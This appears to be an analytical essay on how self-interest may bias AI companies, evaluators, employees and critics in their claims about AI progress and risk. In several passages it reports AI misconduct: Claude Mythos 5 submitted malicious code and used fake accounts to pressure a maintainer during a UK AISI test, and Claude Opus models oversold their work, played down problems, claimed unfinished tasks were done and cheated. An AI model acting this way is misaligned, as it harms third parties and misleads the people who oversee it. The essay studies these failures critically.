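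An earlier report gives slightly more reason to suspect a lean towards low figures. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found inadequate support for its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Among other problems, Anthropic had used a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as negative, which presumably made its case look stronger. METR still accepted the conclusion because later evidence showed that the model couldn't do such research. Two reports with the same lean are not much of a pattern, and the miscounted answer may be carelessness. But Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the August report with a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic didn't have to disclose.

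### The redactions

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said the missing details were confidential and could help competitors speed up their own work. This reason is hard to assess because withholding the details serves both Anthropic's commercial interest in protecting its methods and the public's interest in not speeding up AI progress that may be dangerously fast.

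Because of the redactions, readers have only the benchmark index and METR's assurances to rely on. The index alone might not persuade a sceptic. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump rather than a lasting change in the rate of progress. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

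METR also has interests that could bias it. It took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the models for the work. It needs companies to give it access again, which could make it lenient, but its work attracts more attention when its findings are alarming. Mowshowitz says METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, which is some reassurance that it wasn't confirming what it already believed.

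Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that it broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but couldn't provide the redacted material. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off the company was still assessing.

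The committee chair replied the same day, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish something but doesn't rule out showing it to a committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He also told Anthropic that its reasoning reinforced concerns that AI developers were putting competition before public safety, which is close to asking the company question 1 directly. His request is a useful test of the stated reason, because if Anthropic is worried only about competitors, confidential access should remove most of that worry, apart from the risk of a leak.

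### Two cases involving the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests AI models. In July 2026, during one of its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic and the institute both published accounts of the incident in October.

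The institute ran the test, so it would benefit from an account that blamed the model, while Anthropic built the model and would benefit from one that blamed the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* mentions that the test ran with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. But Anthropic also called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". This is a statement against interest, and it is more credible because Anthropic would be worse off if people believed it.

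*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* describes a test of whether the model attacked because it thought its target was fictional, which would have been a convenient excuse for Anthropic. The institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The rate of attacks didn't fall, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. This is the kind of check that step 5 calls for, because it could have shown that the excuse was true. Newer Claude models attacked less in the same scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

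OpenAI's rating of its own models raises the opposite worry, that a company might overstate what its models can do. The company rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework. Calling a product dangerous may bring the company extra restrictions, but it also advertises how powerful the product is. A check on the rating therefore has to be able to show that it is too high.

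The institute published such a check in December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Both models broke into its hardest simulated company network without help in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The institute concluded that the result supports the rating. The models had their safeguards off, no defenders were active on the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The test is good evidence that the capability OpenAI claimed is real, but weaker evidence of how the models would do against a company that was defending its network.

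### Company ties in AI research

Many academics have ties to AI companies, so academic research may also be subject to self-interested bias. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) looked at AI professors at four leading universities. Of those whose funding sources were known, more than half had received money from large technology companies. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with an industry author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021.

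These studies measure how common the ties are. They can't show that the ties bias results, because they don't compare the findings of researchers with and without ties. Medical researchers have made that comparison many times. Lundh and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, pooled the evidence on drugs and medical devices and found that company-sponsored studies were 27% more likely than others to report that the product worked. This gap might partly reflect companies' skill at choosing which products to test. The comparison is harder in AI, because independent teams seldom run the same study on the same model, and often only the company has full access to it.

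*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to showing a bias in results, though it concerns the companies, not academics with ties to them. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on a popular ranking site before it released Llama 4. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best score will do better partly by luck, even if every score is genuine. Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, a Meta competitor, so the checklist's question about self-interest applies to them as well.

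### What assessors get to see

METR could check Anthropic's August claim only because Anthropic allowed it, and the company could decline individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself. METR's main estimate covers tasks with clear goals and gradable results, and is much less informative about open-ended research.

The terms of these assessments vary a good deal. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and say whether the missing material mattered. This is an improvement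 because readers at least know how much they aren't seeing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, from a pilot earlier in the year with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, except where noted, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

A veto can distort the public record even if a company never uses it, because an assessor who knows about it may soften the wording in advance. Avoiding payment doesn't fully solve the problem. The agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments favoured their clients even when paid a flat fee, and an assessor who spends eleven weeks with a company's staff and hopes to return has some of the same reasons to adopt their view.

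Companies can also refuse an assessment. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to the UK institute for testing. White wrote in December, however, that the company valued its work with the institute. If companies agree more readily to tests they expect to pass, published assessments will make the industry look better than it is. A refusal is only a weak reason for suspicion, since a company may also refuse because of deadlines or secrecy.

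Compulsory access would overcome companies' refusals to share information. Mowshowitz backs a proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report and whatever else the company knows. Lawmakers would still need people who could understand the material, and many of the best qualified people work for AI companies or used to.

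## What AI company employees say and what they stand to gain

People who work at AI companies see unreleased models and internal results, so their public statements are worth listening to. They also gain a lot if their employers succeed. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. The Associated Press reported that it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, the largest initial public offering on record, and that the first day's trading valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. In mid-2025 Anthropic was raising money at a valuation of about $170 billion.

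A hypothetical employee with 20,000 shares would have held stock worth $1.66 million at the offer price. By 4 December the shares had risen about 45% from that price, according to Fortune, and the stock would have been worth $2.4 million.

An ordinary engineer can't move the share price by posting on social media, so equity gives them little reason to lie in a post, though it may still affect what they believe. An executive who decides on releases, or an evaluator whose findings could delay one, can move the price, so they also have a reason to slant their judgement.

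AI company employees can gain status as well as money. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Ivan Vendrov (2026) recalls a co-founder telling him in 2022 that serious people in Washington trusted him. Vendrov thinks he decided to join at that moment. He reconstructed the conversation from memory, but it's a believable account of how status attracts people. Employees also have careers and friendships to protect, and most would like to think their work does good.

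Employees can also gain from saying things that don't favour the company. Many Anthropic employees have friends who worry about AI, and expressing worry themselves may win those friends' approval.

### Paying safety evaluators in cash

Adam Scholl, who writes about AI safety, argues that AI companies should pay their safety evaluators in cash instead of equity. Otherwise an evaluator could lose a huge sum by reporting that a model is too dangerous to release. He made this argument to Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to help Anthropic design Claude's character. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, had already named equity as a possible distortion, along with the company's echo chamber and limits on what he could say publicly.

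Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real, and thought it was worst for the company's leaders, who have the most equity and the most influence. He planned to accept the equity anyway, at least for now, because he wanted money to donate and also valued financial security and the freedom to choose his next job. He also pointed out that a company could pay everyone in cash, or pay only its safety staff in cash while keeping their total pay level with their colleagues'. If safety staff instead had to take a large pay cut, some good researchers would choose to work on making models more capable.

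It is hard to keep pay equal between employees who take cash and those who take shares. Anthropic's valuation rose about tenfold between mid-2025 and its share sale. An evaluator who took cash at the start of that period would have ended up with far less than a colleague who took shares of the same initial value, even after accounting for dilution from new shares.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, replied to Scholl that equity had very little effect on his own decisions. He has made a legally binding pledge to give half of his equity to charity. He conceded that money pledged to charity is still a source of bias, but said that his own pledge added little to it. Colleagues with much larger holdings would give to similar causes, so he already wanted Anthropic to succeed for the sake of those causes.

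There is a good argument that pledging shares to charity doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Thomas says the company matches early employees' donations three to one, on up to half their equity. Suppose an early employee has $1 million in shares and pledges half. They keep $500,000 and, if the match is also in shares, charities get shares worth $2 million, four times what the employee pledged. The employee is less likely to be biased by greed, but the amount going to causes they care about now depends on the share price.

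Thomas also said that when he argued internally for things that would cost Anthropic money, he didn't notice his equity affecting him. Another commenter objected that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, which is also the premise of Kahneman and colleagues' checklist. Thomas accepted that outsiders needn't take his word for it. He thought his social circle and his stable, high-status job biased him far more than his equity did.

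He may be right, since the agents in Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's experiments favoured their clients even when paid a flat fee. An evaluator on a cash salary would still have lunch with the people whose model they might hold back, and would need a good reference. But the fees in the experiments were only a few dollars, and shares worth millions could add to the bias. Paying cash instead of shares seems worthwhile for the few people whose verdict could stop a release, as long as the company doesn't treat it as a substitute for outside evaluators.

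### Why staff expect faster progress

In August 2026 Anthropic surveyed its staff and the American public about the future of AI. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with only 5% of US workers.

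A Korean summary of the survey, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults and reports that the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do. Anthropic published the results a month before its share sale, when it wanted to impress investors. Even if the numbers are right, the gap in expectations has at least three possible explanations.

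The first possible explanation is that staff have better information. Since the groups agreed about current abilities, this information would have to concern unreleased models or the speed of improvement. Staff also use AI far more intensively than most people. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Among Anthropic staff, 59% said that AI cut a task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26% of Americans who use AI at work.

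Self-selection could produce the same gap. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to apply to an AI company, and may have held that view before they saw any internal data. Selection can also work the other way. An OpenAI employee has written that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and that many who do join find it stressful and leave.

The third explanation is motivated belief, since rapid progress would make employees' shares more valuable and their work more important. Motivated people would exaggerate the future but not the present because anyone can check what AI does today. In Gneezy and Saccardo's experiments, early knowledge of a commission biased advisers only when the evidence was ambiguous enough for them to justify biased advice. Forecasts for 2030 rest on evidence that is easily that ambiguous.

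| Explanation | Data that would support it |
|---|---|
| Better information | Outsiders who get the same access come to agree with staff, and staff forecasts prove more accurate |
| Self-selection | New hires already hold these views before their first day |
| Motivated belief | Staff with more equity expect faster progress than colleagues who have the same access and held the same views on joining |

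Anthropic could collect most of this data. Because its valuation rose so fast, two engineers hired a year apart may work with the same models every day but own shares worth very different amounts. If the richer engineer in such pairs is consistently more optimistic, equity is a likely cause, although people who joined earlier may also have been more enthusiastic already. Repeating the survey with the same people would help separate these explanations.

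The available evidence mostly favours information and selection. METR's team reportedly hadn't expected much acceleration at Anthropic, but concluded that there was some after seeing internal data. People in Anthropic's two samples who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in both. One wouldn't expect this from staff who only believed pleasant things about their product.

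The gap also exists outside Anthropic. In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center described a "night and day" difference between the American public's view of AI and the optimism of AI experts. Those experts don't all own Anthropic shares, but they all chose to work on AI, so self-selection could explain the difference.

Forecasters with less at stake would make a better comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that includes superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that most of them qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament. In the institute's June 2026 report, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2047, and the median expert expected this by 2050, both assuming that it happens this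 century. The Anthropic staff's dates are much earlier, but they are for one Nobel-level discovery, which is a far lower bar than beating top professionals at every desk job. Someone could consistently expect the discovery by 2030 and AI that beats those professionals by 2047.

### Are current models "pretty aligned"?

Some AI company employees say current models are "pretty aligned", meaning the models generally try to do what they're supposed to. In spring 2026 an outside safety researcher disputed this after using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long tasks whose results were hard to check. The models often oversold their work, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. On some kinds of task they cheated well over half the time.

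The researcher thought Anthropic's published reports gave a more favorable picture than this. The difference arose partly because the researcher used the models in an unusual way and partly because Anthropic relied too heavily on its own tests and its staff's experience. Commercial incentives to understate problems might explain some of the rest.

An AI company employee replied that current models don't plot against their developers or pursue malign goals of their own, and that they generally admit mistakes when asked. The researcher agreed with much of this, so the two disagreed more about which failures to call "misaligned" than about how the models behave.

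A choice of definition can be self-serving even when every statement that uses it is true. An employee benefits from a definition that current models mostly meet, while a safety researcher benefits from one that they fail. One solution would be to agree on a list of specific behaviours, such as claiming to have finished an incomplete task. People who don't know which company built each model could then look for those behaviours in records of real work. The newest models may well do better than Opus 4.6. The researcher estimated about a 70% chance that these particular problems would shrink greatly within a year.

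### Admissions and resignations

On 10 November 2026, the International Business Times reported, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, said that xAI's forthcoming Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. He also predicted that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months. The first claim deserves more trust than the second because it went against his own interest, while the prediction promoted his company's product.

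Musk risked little even by admitting Grok 4.8's weakness, since customers would have discovered it soon after the release. Admitting a weakness can also make a speaker's next claim more persuasive, so Musk's candor about Grok 4.8 is not a good reason to believe the forecast about Grok 5.

Employees who resign can give up far more. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon publicly left Anthropic, after three years of research into training AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports Coxon's view that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought that OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were racing anyway because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

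Coxon left a well-paid job shortly before a share sale, which is good evidence that he meant what he said but much weaker evidence that he was right. Nolan's article doesn't mention what happened to Coxon's shares, and people who leave technology companies can often keep shares they have already earned. A public resignation can also bring attention and new job offers. People who leave because they are bored, or who think the dangers are exaggerated, seldom announce it in a long post, so the public hears from an unrepresentative group.

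Two senior colleagues who stayed confirmed part of what Coxon said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at over 10%, and said the company didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Their statements are stronger evidence about the size of the danger than Coxon's resignation, because Hubinger and Marks have access to the same kind of information and still have reasons to protect the company. Their statements are less useful for judging whether it is right to keep working there, since both have a personal interest in believing that it is.

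The best-known OpenAI case involved a larger known sacrifice. Daniel Kokotajlo left in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. After Vox reported on the agreements, OpenAI said it wouldn't take back shares that former staff had already earned. Kokotajlo kept his and became a prominent writer on AI risk. His refusal is still strong evidence of sincerity, because he expected to lose the shares when he refused.

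### Are warnings of catastrophe marketing?

Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all said that AI could cause human extinction. Critics on the American left and Republican politicians such as Ted Cruz and JD Vance have suggested that such warnings serve the industry. The warnings make AI sound powerful enough to be worth buying, and fear might lead governments to pass rules that only big companies can afford to follow.

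One objection is that if talk of extinction sold AI, the richest technology companies should have wanted to join in, but they mostly took the opposite line. In 2016, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fears of an AI overlord "more hysterical" than valid, and in 2018 Jeff Bezos of Amazon called them overhyped. But start-ups and established giants may need different messages, because a start-up has to convince investors that its technology will matter, while a giant mainly wants regulators to leave it alone.

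Sam Altman's record fits either theory. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By late 2023, when OpenAI was hugely successful, he was saying that he didn't think everyone would die. He could have used the fear while it was useful and then dropped it. Or he could have been sincere at first and later changed his mind or come under pressure from investors and lawyers. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules, so they don't seem to have been using fear to get that kind of regulation.

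The estimates also don't look like something a company made up. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. Hubinger's figure is close to the 10%. Saying that Anthropic has no plan for controlling superintelligence also seems unlikely to win customers.

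Some warnings are weaker evidence than others of what the speaker believes. A warning in a securities filing, for example, may only show that the lawyers were careful. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow down automated AI development. A slowdown could reduce the value of their shares, but each employee risked very little by adding one signature among 1,300.

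Most of these warnings are probably sincere. Self-interest is more likely to affect what the speakers conclude from them. Coxon described a belief at Anthropic that the company must race because its rivals would be less careful, and employees of other AI companies often believe much the same about their own. At most one company can be the most careful, so many of these employees must be wrong, and their mistaken belief favors keeping their jobs.

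Thomas finds it extremely implausible that Anthropic's leaders are coordinating to deceive their staff, partly because so many of those staff had already quit OpenAI in protest. He finds it much more plausible that leaders sometimes report things selectively, in self-serving ways that don't feel deceptive to them.

### What critics stand to gain

Critics of AI companies have stakes too. A safety organisation raises money more easily when donors are frightened, and someone who has warned of disaster for ten years would be embarrassed to have been wrong. Musk has warned about extinction for over a decade and now owns a company that competes with the ones he criticises. Critics also spend their time with people who agree with them, which could bias them as Thomas fears his colleagues bias him.

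Some of the financial interests of AI safety organisations favour the AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the largest funders of AI safety work, were early investors in Anthropic. Anthropic employees have pledged large amounts of equity to charity, and safety organisations can expect some of that money. A group that hopes for a donation has a reason to go easy on Anthropic, even if it never takes money from the company itself.

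A few critics have given up money over their views. One turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth about $1 billion, because he didn't want to signal that starting another AI company was a good idea. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it. Any group in that movement that criticises Anthropic now may be giving up donations from Anthropic's employees, which makes its criticism more credible than the same criticism from a rival company.
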